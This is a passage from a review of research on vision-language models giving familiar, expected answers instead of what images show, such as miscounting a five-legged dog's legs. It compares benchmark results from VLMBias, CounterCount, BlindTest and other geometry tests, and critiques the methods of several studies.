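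Compared with randomly chosen objects, unexpected objects raised GPT-5's misses from 18.5% to 28.1%, and plausible but absent objects raised its false reports from 3.9% to 15.6%. Further training on 600 similar questions reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's false reports from 15.3% to 10.2%, but its misses only from 25.5% to 24.1%.

Li, Ling and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the mismatch between object and scene. But changing the object in the question also changes the object's size and visibility. Small objects make up 44.8% of the present objects in ORIC and 27.6% in POPE. Size cannot fully explain the lower scores, because GPT-5 also found fewer of the large objects in ORIC (84.34%) than in POPE (94.30%). With absent objects, a model may confuse one object with another. In one pilot question, the researchers asked about a sheep in a rural scene that contained a cow. A model that answered yes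 may have mistaken the cow for a sheep, regardless of the scene.

Keeping the object and changing its surroundings is a cleaner test. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) did this with 35 image-recognition models, which name objects but do not answer questions in text. Removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12–16 percentage points, and recognition declined as object and background became less related in meaning. When the object was absent, some models still listed it among their top five guesses up to about 40% of the time. Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, found a similar effect in VLMs, where the scene helped the models name objects that belonged in it but distracted them from objects that did not.

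*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer VLMs: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the thinking version of Gemini 3 Flash. Each of its 124 generated scenes contains one object that is unusual for the scene, and the researchers removed one expected object from each. They also tried to strengthen the models' expectations by adding sentences such as "I am certain there is no [unusual object]." These sentences also test whether a model gives in to a user, so the combined score doesn't measure reliance on scene context alone.

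Wang and colleagues cropped images to remove most or all of the scene and asked the models a neutral question. GPT-5.2 still missed 12.5% of the odd objects, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 11.3% and Gemini 3 Flash missed 7.3%. The wider scene can't have caused these misses. Some objects were hard to recognise in themselves, and without the crops, researchers could have wrongly attributed those misses to context. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2.

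### When relying on context is a mistake

Using context is often sensible. In the example collection, 80% of kitchens have a stove, so the odds that a given kitchen has one are 4 to 1 before anyone looks for it. What the image shows should then change those odds:

odds after looking = odds before looking × P(view | stove) / P(view | no stove)

If the place where a stove might stand is too dark to make out, the view is equally likely with or without a stove, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and yes is the best guess. If the photograph clearly shows bare counters along every wall, the view might be 100 times less likely with a stove than without one. The odds then fall to 0.04 to 1, a probability of about 4%, and a model that still answers yes is giving the scene too much weight.

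By this standard, many of the answers in BEAF are probably errors of judgement, since the edited photographs often show plain background where the object used to be. The small objects in ORIC are less clear, because the local evidence may be weak. Both tests also contain far more exceptions to the usual pairings of objects and scenes than ordinary photographs do. A model that used everyday frequencies as well as possible would lose points on these exceptions, so a low score doesn't prove that its reasoning is poor. But someone who asks whether a particular kitchen has a stove usually wants to know about that kitchen, often because it might be an exception.

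People also use context and have more trouble recognizing objects in unexpected surroundings. This makes the models' errors less strange, but it doesn't show that people make them as often. *BEAF*, ORIC and *DO-Bench* used people to check or label images, not as a comparison group. The closest human comparison is in *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which involves missing parts instead of missing objects. Annotators noticed 98% of the removed parts, while nine VLMs released in 2026 noticed 40–70%.

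These experiments on whole objects test whether a model correctly reports an object's presence, not whether it judges geometry, such as how far the ball is from the batter or which way the train faces. A hallucinated ball is therefore not semantic anchoring as defined earlier, although the scene's identity may produce both kinds of error. To test geometry, a researcher could mark two points, change the scene around them from a kitchen to plain grey, and ask the model for the distance between them each time. Some existing experiments are closer to this test. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from images of altered logos and animals, and some spatial benchmarks place familiar objects in unusual arrangements.

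## Familiar objects with altered parts

Adding a leg to a dog leaves the animal recognisable but changes the correct leg count, so it tests semantic anchoring more directly than changing the scene around an object. Vo and colleagues' VLMBias, the source of the five-legged dog, and Alzahrani and colleagues' CounterCount both rely mainly on such pictures. Both teams found that models often give the canonical answer, but they disagree about what triggers this error and whether larger models are worse.

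### Seven kinds of altered picture

VLMBias contains 1,392 images, made up of 464 pictures at three sizes each. Vo and colleagues used image generators for the animals and logos, drew the rest with code, and checked the results by hand. They worded the questions neutrally, for example by asking "How many legs does this animal have?" and calling the Nike swoosh a "stylized curve".

Of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini reasoned before answering, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 did not. All five first named the familiar subjects in 66 unaltered pictures and counted their parts with 100% accuracy. On VLMBias, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, with a bias rate of 75.70%.

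| Pictures | Alteration | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | An extra leg on 23 birds and 68 mammals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | Extra stripes, curves, circles, points or prongs | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or less | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced, in Western or Chinese chess | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or less | 2.26% | 93.45% |
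| Optical illusions | Half original, half altered | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44% | 43.45% |

The illusions distort the averages because their questions are yes/no, where guessing gives 50% accuracy and practically every wrong answer counts as biased. Without the illusions, the average accuracy falls to 11.4% and the bias rate rises to 80.1%.

The patterned grids are a useful comparison because they contain no familiar objects. Each cell holds dots or tally marks, with more toward the centre, and one cell has the wrong number or shape of marks. The researchers invented the pattern, so the models could not have learned it in training, but 43.45% of the answers still gave the number that would fit the surrounding cells. Expectations formed from the picture itself can therefore cause the same kind of error as prior knowledge about dogs.

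Reasoning made a clear difference only for chess pieces. The three reasoning models scored between 26.74% and 44.10% on them, and the other two scored about 9%. GPT-5, which the researchers added later, scored 84.72% on chess pieces but only 4.76% on animals, and 30.72% overall. Grok 4 scored 17.71% overall.

The errors were also stable. When the researchers ran o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 five times, the most common answer to a question made up 92.79% of the answers on average. In another test, all five models saw the original and the altered animal side by side and were asked whether the two had the same number of legs. They correctly answered no only 11.76% of the time. This could result from semantic anchoring, since both pictures show a dog and dogs have four legs, or from a failure to compare the pictures.

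The human test covered only the animals. Each of 78 people viewed the pictures for a fixed time and then chose a number. On the altered animals, people who had 0.2 seconds were right 50.00% of the time, and 34.44% of their answers were the canonical number. With two seconds, they were right 93.75% of the time. So people also tend to give the canonical number after a glance, but a slightly longer look is enough to correct this. The other six kinds of picture have no comparable human scores, so there is no human score to compare with the overall 17.05%.

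### What removing the background removed

Vo and colleagues report that removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, to 38.14%, and lowered the bias rate from 75.70% to 35.12%. They conclude that the background encourages the canonical answer. However, they used different methods for different kinds of pictures. They cropped animal pictures to the lower half, which also removed the head and much of the body. They isolated logos from the surrounding photographs. They redrew flags and other abstract pictures, sometimes making them look substantially different from the originals.

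The experiment therefore makes the whole subject harder to recognise, which tests semantic anchoring more directly than testing the effect of scenery would. But cropping may also give the legs a larger share of the visual tokens, so some of the improvement could come from better detail.

Canonical answers fell by 40.58 points, but correct answers rose by only 21.09 points. Answers that were neither rose from 7.25% to 26.74%. So recognising the subject produced many of the canonical answers, but the models often still could not count the parts when they did not recognise it.

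Cropping the pictures to the legs had the same effect on LLaVA-OneVision-S, the small model whose encoder could distinguish four legs from five. The model called 78.30% of the five-legged animals four-legged, down from 99.43%, but its accuracy on four-legged and five-legged animals together fell from 49.71% to 41.95%.

A strong hint had an even more lopsided effect on o4-mini. The researchers showed it a normal animal and a five-legged one, both correctly labelled, and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on animals fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%. Nearly 79% of its answers were now wrong numbers other than the usual one.

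With the same hint, GPT-4.1's score rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. But three quarters of the test animals had five legs, like the unusual animal in the example. A model that always answered "five" would have scored about 75%, so GPT-4.1's improvement is weak evidence that it counted the legs.

### Instructions, tools and pointing

Milder instructions had little effect. Telling the five models to ignore prior knowledge and use only the image raised their average accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. Asking them to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy on animals by 0.67 points.

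Vo and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens, peaked at around 40% and then declined, which they attribute to overthinking. But they did not set the length of the models' reasoning, which may have been longest on the hardest questions. Testing whether long reasoning lowers accuracy would require asking the same questions with different limits on reasoning length.

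The evidence on tools has a similar problem. With Python tools for cropping and zooming, o4-mini scored 25.08%, compared with 23.18% without tools on pictures of the same size. It used the tools for only 29.66% of the questions and got 51.59% of those right. This accuracy suggests that using the tools more often would help, but o4-mini may have used them on the questions where they were most useful. On questions about animals, it got only 8.33% right even when it used the tools.

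Models trained to point at things did far better on animals. Moondream-2B lists the coordinates of every item it finds, and the researchers used the length of the list as its count. It scored 74.36% on animals, and Molmo-72B scored 90.11% when it used pointing. The extra legs are therefore visible enough for a VLM to count. Pointing is not a general solution, though, as Moondream-2B scored 1.79% on game boards and 0% on patterned grids.

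### Pictures with few parts to count

Some VLMBias pictures require counting to large numbers, such as 31 chess pieces or 20 lines on a Go board, so a model could fail even without a canonical answer to distract it. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the numbers in CounterCount small. They used Google's image generator Nano Banana to make an ordinary picture and then change the number of one part, such as giving a giraffe five heads or a car six wheels. The resulting 554 pairs cover 379 subjects, from geckos to currency symbols.

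In the main test, the 16 models chose from four numbers: the number shown, the usual number and two others. They answered without reasoning, in at most 128 tokens. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones.

People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human answer for each picture was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a short counting test, so occasional individual mistakes don't show in the scores. A typical person would probably score a little lower.

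The canonical number made up 77% of the errors on altered pictures, compared with the 33% expected if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

Models often gave the canonical number even when it was not listed as an option. When they had to write the number themselves, they were right 46.8% of the time and gave the canonical number 39.3% of the time, which is 74% of their errors.

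Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) scored highest on altered pictures.

Accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when there were two parts to 20% when there were seven or more, but ordinary pictures showed no such decline. If the models had been counting the parts in ordinary pictures, they should have made more errors as the number of parts increased. More likely, they recalled the number for ordinary objects and were bad at counting to seven when recall didn't help.

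Accuracy also varied by subject. It was 20% on altered insects and other crawling creatures and 82% on altered buildings, with bias rates of 73% and 9%. Models probably have a much stronger prior for the number of legs on a spider than for the number of chimneys on a cottage. But chimneys are also larger and easier to tell apart than legs, so these figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the prior and how much from the difficulty of seeing the parts.

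Models gave canonical answers more often when parts were removed (a bias rate of 64–67%) than when parts were added (22–36%). Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models overlook missing parts more easily. Another possible reason is that when an ordinary photograph shows only three of a cat's legs, the fourth is usually hidden, so "four" is a sensible answer to how many legs the cat has. However, the researchers checked that the edited areas were fully visible, and people had little trouble with the pictures.

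### Small gains from blurring, warnings and reasoning

Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways of making models rely more on the picture. The table shows the average change on altered pictures in the multiple-choice test, in percentage points.

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Bias rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
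| Turning on reasoning | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Increasing attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Blurring makes the subject harder to recognise while keeping the parts countable, much like the background removal in VLMBias. The small gain suggests that recognition causes some of the errors. The gain may understate this effect, because the sharp parts often reveal the subject, as a feather does for a bird.

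Even when warned that counts might be unrealistic and told to count only what they saw, the models averaged only 53.8% on altered pictures. People given the same warning scored 97.8%, almost exactly what they scored without it. The warning had little effect on results for ordinary pictures, so the models did not simply start avoiding the usual number.

The researchers tested reasoning on small and large versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They compared the models' usual behaviour to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast, automatic thinking) and reasoning to his slower System 2. The results fit this comparison only loosely. If haste were the main problem, several thousand tokens of reasoning should have helped by more than 3.8 points.

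In the attention experiment, the researchers added log α (with α = 2 or 3) to the language model's attention score for each visual token that covers a counted part. This multiplies the token's attention weight by α before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. For example, if the counted parts would otherwise receive 4% of the attention, setting α = 3 raises their share to 0.12 / (0.96 + 0.12), or about 11%.

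The researchers changed only the 5–10% of attention calculations that already focused most on the counted parts, and in some settings they also hid all other visual tokens. The gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B, the most accurate model, to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Without any intervention, the counted parts in Qwen3-VL-8B received 35.2% more attention when the answer was correct than when it was wrong.

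### Does the name or the picture trigger the canonical answer?

The two benchmarks seem to disagree about whether an object's name affects accuracy. Vo and colleagues found that printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 points on average. Naming the subject in the question lowered the average accuracy of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 4.75 points. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced specific names with general ones, such as "parrot" with "animal", and found almost no change.

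These results are compatible if models usually recognise the subject from the picture. Naming a parrot then gives the model no new information, but a name can matter when the model wouldn't already give the canonical answer. In VLMBias, chess pieces accounted for more than half of the drop in accuracy from naming the subject in the question, with o4-mini falling from 44.10% to 15.62% on them. Naming the subject made no difference to either model on animals, but both were already near 0%.

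The experiment by Alzahrani and colleagues supports the claim that the picture is enough to trigger the canonical answer. It does not establish their stronger conclusion that the knowledge must come from the vision side. The language model could still store the fact that parrots have two legs and retrieve it once the visual tokens indicate a parrot.

### Are larger models worse?

Vo and colleagues found higher bias rates in larger open models, whose errors were more often canonical. The rate rose from 52.56% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 67.94% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and from 58.96% for Pixtral-12B to 72.31% for Pixtral-Large. Accuracy fell from 16.62% to 13.87% in the Qwen pair but rose from 12.15% to 13.60% in the Pixtral pair.

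In CounterCount, larger models generally had higher accuracy and lower bias rates than smaller models from the same family. Gemma 3, the oldest family in the test, was the exception, so the disagreement may reflect a change between generations of models. It may also reflect the pictures, because better counting is more likely to help when there are only a few parts. Two pairs of models are too few to establish that larger models were generally worse even in 2025.

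The two closed models in CounterCount, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse than the best open models. Alzahrani and colleagues take this as a sign that size alone doesn't remove the bias, but they can only presume that the closed models are larger.

### Altered colours, sizes and relations

Models' answers sometimes follow the image even when it conflicts with learned associations. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested three open, non-reasoning models, each with about seven billion parameters. They altered pictures of familiar objects to show unusual colours, such as a blue strawberry, or unusual relative sizes, such as a fly larger than a strawberry. When asked about "this" object, every model scored above 80% on the altered pictures. Qwen2-VL answered correctly for 94.01% of the altered sizes and 98.18% of the ordinary ones.

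The more serious errors were the opposite kind, in which the picture overrode correct knowledge. When the researchers showed Qwen2-VL a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are, it gave the usual colour only 47.48% of the time, compared with 87.13% when the picture showed an ordinary strawberry. They inspected the models' layers and found that the models often favoured the usual answer at first, then switched to the answer from the image in the middle or later layers.

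Relative size is a geometric property, so this result is direct evidence that identity does not always override geometry. But the colours and sizes were easy to see, because the objects were on plain backgrounds and each property applied to the whole object. An extra leg is harder to see because it takes up little of the picture and the model must separate it from the other legs. Identity probably has more influence when the visual evidence is harder to extract.

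*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers these kinds of conflict with 300 pairs of generated pictures. A third of the pairs involve unusual numbers of parts, a third unusual relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat, and a third unusual attributes, such as a blue banana. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and even strong models frequently gave the usual answer.

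To compare models that differ in general ability, Chen and colleagues calculate the share of ordinary accuracy that a model loses on altered pictures:

relative loss = (accuracy on ordinary pictures − accuracy on altered pictures) / accuracy on ordinary pictures

For the averages in CounterCount, this gives (91.6 − 49.5) / 91.6, or about 46%.

A model can get the ordinary picture right by recalling the usual number of parts, even if it can't count them. So when it gets the ordinary picture right and the altered one wrong, we can't conclude, as Chen and colleagues do, that the best explanation is its knowledge overriding the evidence rather than an inability to count.

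Some of the questions are also poor tests of vision. One asks about the density of a piece of foam, which a viewer can infer from a picture but not see. Another asks what is unusual about a whale's surroundings, both when the whale is in a fish tank and when it is in the ocean, so the wording suggests an anomaly even when there is none.

### Altered optical illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. "Equal" is the well-known answer, so a model can give it without comparing the circles. If an experimenter resizes one of the inner circles so that the two differ, "equal" becomes wrong. In VLMBias, GPT-4.1 correctly judged 92.17% of the original illusions and 5.05% of the altered ones.

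These figures could also result from a general tendency to call things equal. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, therefore added control pictures, which keep the shapes to be compared but remove whatever causes the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. They tested 15 models on 27 illusions. For each picture, they separately asked whether the shapes were the same and whether they were different, and gave a model credit only if it answered both correctly.

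| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% |

The researchers divide the drop in accuracy on the illusions by the drop on the controls. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.72% to 4.45% on the illusions and from 96.55% to 52.24% on the controls, which gives a ratio of 1.97. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the familiar illusion makes the model miss changes it can detect elsewhere. But GPT-5 also failed on nearly half of the altered controls, where there was no illusion to recall, so its poor ability to compare accounts for a large part of its failure.

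The ratio can be misleading for weaker models. It is only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B because that model's accuracy on the original illusions was already too low to fall much further. The individual scores are more informative. Adding the illusion lowered Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy by about 21 points on original pictures and 22 on altered ones. If the model had been recalling the famous answer, the illusion should not have hurt its accuracy on the originals, where that answer is right, so the surrounding shapes probably made the comparison harder. The illusion lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 5 points on the originals and 48 on the altered pictures, which is much better evidence of recall.

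Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, these instructions raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by 63.97 points but lowered it on the originals by 84.30. The researchers describe this as a switch from recall to visual analysis. However, a model that had begun to compare the shapes properly should have stayed accurate on the originals. GPT-5 more likely switched from usually answering "same" to usually answering "different". Testing the instructions only on altered pictures would have made this look like a large improvement.

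### Whether reasoning returns to the image

Reasoning models often write that they will check the picture again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether this makes any difference. They let a model reason about one picture, then replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different right answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let it continue. They tested 15 open models on 800 pairs of pictures, mostly from mathematics problems.

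Most models did not detect the change. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking was right 88.8% of the time when given only the second picture, but 34.1% after the swap. The swap lowered accuracy by 48.3 percentage points for the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B and by 17.9 points for the version without extended reasoning. Models scored about equally well on the two sets of pictures when given them separately, so the second pictures were not much harder than the first.

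When a new user message asked Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking to check the image again, its accuracy after the swap rose to 85.4%. This worked much better than when the same idea appeared in the model's own reasoning. The model could therefore still use the picture after long reasoning.

The models in this test stuck to their earlier text rather than to the identity of a familiar object, so the test doesn't involve semantic anchoring. But the result may explain why reasoning helps so little with altered objects. If a model writes early on that a dog has four legs, the rest of its reasoning may build on that sentence without using the picture again.

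This can only be part of the explanation, because the request to double-check in VLMBias also came in a new user message, yet it raised accuracy by just 2.70 points. The comparison is rough, since the two studies tested different models. Still, a model that looks again at a five-legged dog may well repeat its mistake, because the unchanged picture offers no new evidence, as a swapped one would.

### Objections to the tests

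Most of the pictures are artificial, and generated images may contain flaws that confuse models but not people. Such flaws can't explain all the results, because Vo and colleagues drew the game boards with code, and models did almost as badly on them as on the animals. The researchers also found no sign that models did better or worse on pictures from their own developer's image generator. CounterCount, however, contains only generated pictures. Testing models on photographs of real exceptions, such as three-legged dogs and four-leaf clovers, would show whether its results hold for real images too.

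Small and thin parts are a more serious problem. In early tests, Vo and colleagues found that some models, including o4-mini, could count four stripes on an altered Adidas logo on a white background. They then placed the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder. This gave the logos a familiar setting but also made them smaller, so the results can't show which change mattered more. Accuracy was 17.57% on shoe logos and 0.44% on car logos, which take up less of the picture. Difficulty seeing fine detail is less likely to explain the results on animals, because the pointing models counted the legs well.

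Large numbers make counting errors likely on chessboards, Go boards and some flags. But a model that lost count among 20 lines should give various wrong numbers, whereas 93.45% of the answers about game boards were exactly the standard number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also scored 74.26% in an earlier test of counting rows and columns in plain grids, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, scored 1.79% on the altered game boards. The two tests used different grids, but counting ability alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

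The last objection is that CounterCount measured most models with reasoning off, whereas people use the strongest models with reasoning on for difficult questions. The 3.8-point gain from reasoning comes from four open models, each run once. Alzahrani and colleagues did not turn reasoning on for GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. VLMBias included reasoning models, but the newest were GPT-5 and Grok 4, and only o4-mini had tools. None of the studies of altered pictures tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The studies therefore don't show how often a current leading model would miscount the dog's legs if it could reason at length and zoom in on each leg.

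## Tests on bare shapes and unfamiliar symbols

A model that miscounts a dog's legs may be relying on what it knows about dogs, or it may just be bad at counting them. One way to find out is to ask similar questions about lines, circles and symbols that have little or no meaning.

The expected effect of removing an image's meaning depends on which answer that meaning favoured. Recognising the dog suggests the wrong number of legs, so making it unrecognisable should help. But in ordinary pictures recognition usually suggests the right answer, so models that rely on it should do worse when the meaning is removed and the geometry stays the same.

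A low score on bare shapes doesn't by itself show that a model relies on object identity over geometry, because the model may just be poor at geometry. Testing for that reliance requires a comparison with meaningful pictures that pose the same geometric problem, which most of the benchmarks don't include. Simple shapes can also have meanings. Five interlocking rings are the Olympic logo, and anyone who recognises an octagon knows it has eight sides without counting them.

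### Lines, circles and grids

Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) introduced BlindTest, a set of seven tasks on simple drawings, in *Vision language models are blind*. They tested four leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of these were reasoning models.

| Task | Guessing | Average of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two bent lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33.33% | 56.84% |
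| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.00% | 86.70% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.77% | 79.36% |
| Count overlapping circles (5 to 9) | 20.00% | 39.44% |
| Count overlapping pentagons (5 to 9) | 20.00% | 30.99% |
| Count nested squares (2 to 5) | 25.00% | 74.99% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55% | 47.35% |
| Count the single-coloured paths between two stations on a simple subway map | 33.33% | 48.90% |

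The models averaged 58.07% overall, with circles and pentagons counted separately even though they belong to one task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 77.84%. The researchers expected people to score 100%. Reasoning didn't help at the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.75%, and its reasoning version scored 71.59%.

Many of the errors arose because the shapes were too close together. When the circles no longer overlapped, both Claude models counted them correctly at least 96% of the time. So these models could count that many circles, but had trouble telling where one ended and the next began. Semantic anchoring can't explain the difference, because separated circles have no more meaning than overlapping ones.

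Anchoring on the Olympic logo explains some of the errors on overlapping circles. All four models were at least 83% accurate with five circles, the number in the logo. With six, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to almost zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted an image with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. Its score on the whole task was 20.25%, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "five". The models gave this answer much less often for pentagons, which don't form a famous logo.

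The grid tests come closest to comparing more and less meaningful pictures of the same geometry. The models counted the rows and columns of empty grids correctly 34.37% of the time. Putting one random English word in each cell raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.13% to 53.03% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 59.84% to 88.68%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that this is because models are more familiar with tables that contain text. But the words also make the cells easier to tell apart, and a model can count words by reading them. Filling the cells with differently coloured blobs would help separate these explanations.

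The researchers also trained probes on the vision encoders of two small models. Phi-3.5 scored 33.14% on line crossings, about the same as guessing, while a probe on its encoder's vectors scored 99.47%. For LLaVA-OneVision-S, the figures were 37.78% and 100%. The encoders' vectors therefore contained the necessary information, at least in a form that a probe trained on 4,410 such drawings could use.

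Singh, Gupta and Garg (2025), in *Are VLMs Really Blind*, found another sign that models don't use all the visual information they take in. They had GPT-4o mini write a caption guided by keywords from the question, and a second model answer from the caption alone. Average accuracy on eight tasks like those in BlindTest rose from 43.88% to 58.00%. Accuracy on judging whether two lines cross rose from 58% to 96%, but the gains on counting tasks were small and inconsistent.

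BlindTest is now nearly solved, so the 2024 average is a poor guide to current models. Qwen reports scores of 75.8% for GPT-5-mini, 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.9% for its own Qwen3.5-27B. But current models do poorly on a different set of basic visual puzzles, where Qwen3.5-27B scored no more than 44.6%, and Qwen lists 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 49.7% for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Counting the sides of polygons

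A model can find the number of sides of a regular polygon by counting them, or by recognising the shape and recalling the number. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two methods. They asked 13 models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, to name the shapes in about 2,000 images, from triangles to octagons, and to count their sides.

Nearly all of the models did well on triangles and squares, but most scored close to 0% on heptagons. When the researchers asked in text how many sides a heptagon has, every model's language component answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the low scores.

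GPT-4o named 92% of the heptagons correctly but counted the sides correctly for only 58%. Rudman and colleagues take this as evidence that it recognises shapes without using the image to reason about them. But GPT-4o also often failed to use the name. For at least 34% of the heptagons, it gave the right name and the wrong number of sides, although it had learned that heptagons have seven. If it had relied on the identity it recognised, it would have answered seven. The two questions were separate, so it may not have named the shape when it was asked to count.

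Scores on a single shape can also be misleading. LLaVA-NeXT correctly counted the sides of 99% of octagons and 0% of hexagons, probably because it answered "eight" for both.

The researchers then used shapes that the models were less likely to have seen. They joined two regular polygons, with s₁ and s₂ sides, along one side. This removes the shared side from each, so the new outline should have s₁ + s₂ − 2 sides. A triangle on a square, for example, makes a house shape with 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 sides. Most models scored 0% on most of these combinations. But the rule fails for a triangle on a hexagon. At each end of the shared side, the angles add up to 60° + 120° = 180°, so two pairs of sides merge into straight lines and the outline has five sides, not seven. Models scored among their best on this combination, so those scores are hard to interpret.

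The clearest evidence that models recall side counts instead of counting comes from arrows, stars and plus signs. GPT-4o gave the correct number of sides for 89% of arrows and 88% of plus signs, but all 13 models scored 0% when the researchers placed an arrow on top of a plus sign. The combined shape has 15 sides, only three more than a plus sign, so a model that had counted the sides of the plus sign should have got at least some of the combined shapes right.

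With a random letter beside each side of a heptagon, GPT-4o scored 7% when asked directly and 93% when the prompt told it to use the letters. On the combined arrow and plus sign, its score rose from 3% to 96%. Without labels, asking it to reason step by step only raised its score from 22% to 41% on heptagons and from 0% to 1% on the combined shape. The labels turn the problem into counting letters, much as the words do in the BlindTest grids. They are a useful workaround, but the higher scores aren't evidence that the model has become better at seeing sides.

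Rudman and colleagues blame the vision encoder, which they call "shape-blind". In LLaVA-OneVision's encoder, 99.1% of the images most similar to a triangle were also triangles, but only 41.1% of those most similar to a heptagon were heptagons. This seems to contradict the BlindTest probes, but both results could hold if the encoder represents heptagons and octagons in similar ways and still contains enough information to tell them apart. Similarity depends on whatever differs most between the vectors, which could be colour or size, whereas a trained probe can find a small difference that has little effect on overall similarity.

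### Points and diagrams

In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge elementary geometry without working it out. Their benchmark has 2,500 problems in 25 categories, such as whether three points lie on a line, which of two triangles is larger, or where the midpoint of a segment is. Each problem comes in three forms: text with coordinates, an image that shows only the labelled points, and an image with the lines drawn in. The researchers tested more than 45 models and marked an answer wrong if the model added any reasoning, even if the answer was right, so the scores also depend on how well a model follows instructions.

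The best model, from the GPT-4.1 family, reached about 65%, and the best open model about 55%. People scored about 74.5% on the multiple-choice problems when shown the images with only points. Each human answer was the majority vote of three crowd workers.

The scores behind these averages vary widely by task and format. When shown only points, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than chance at judging whether three points lay on a line (51%) or whether a shape was symmetrical (47%). It scored 100% and 99% when the lines were drawn in. The lines added no meaning to the pictures, but the model no longer had to infer them. Some models can judge bare geometry well when the relevant figure is visible.

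Vision-language models can't reliably identify every geometric property. On yes/no questions about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, models averaged about 49% with points and 50% with full diagrams, no better than guessing. People scored 92% from the points alone.

The published scores for LLaVA-Mini with full diagrams are identical in all 13 categories to those for Qwen2.5-7B with text alone. This suggests a copying error, so the scores need checking.

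Abdullaeva and colleagues conclude that the encoder contains the geometric information, because a linear probe on a frozen encoder solves the tasks almost perfectly. Their figures are a little weaker than that. The probe scored 97.4% on full diagrams when the researchers retrained the encoder along with it, and 92.6% when they froze the encoder. With the frozen encoder, the probe scored 72.9% on images with only points, so some of the difficulty with points probably arises in the encoder.

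### Turning and completing solids

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to three dimensions in *PURESPACE*. A program builds abstract solids by stacking irregular blocks. The model sees one solid and four options, and must choose the same solid turned by 45 degrees (rotation), its view from above (projection), or the piece that would complete it into a cube (completion). In the easy version, the wrong options come from other solids. In the hard version, each wrong option differs from the right one by a single moved corner.

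| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.00% | 25.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.14% | 35.50% |
| GPT-4o | 36.28% | 44.50% |
| GPT-5 | 38.64% | 34.53% |
| People | 97.08% | 94.17% |

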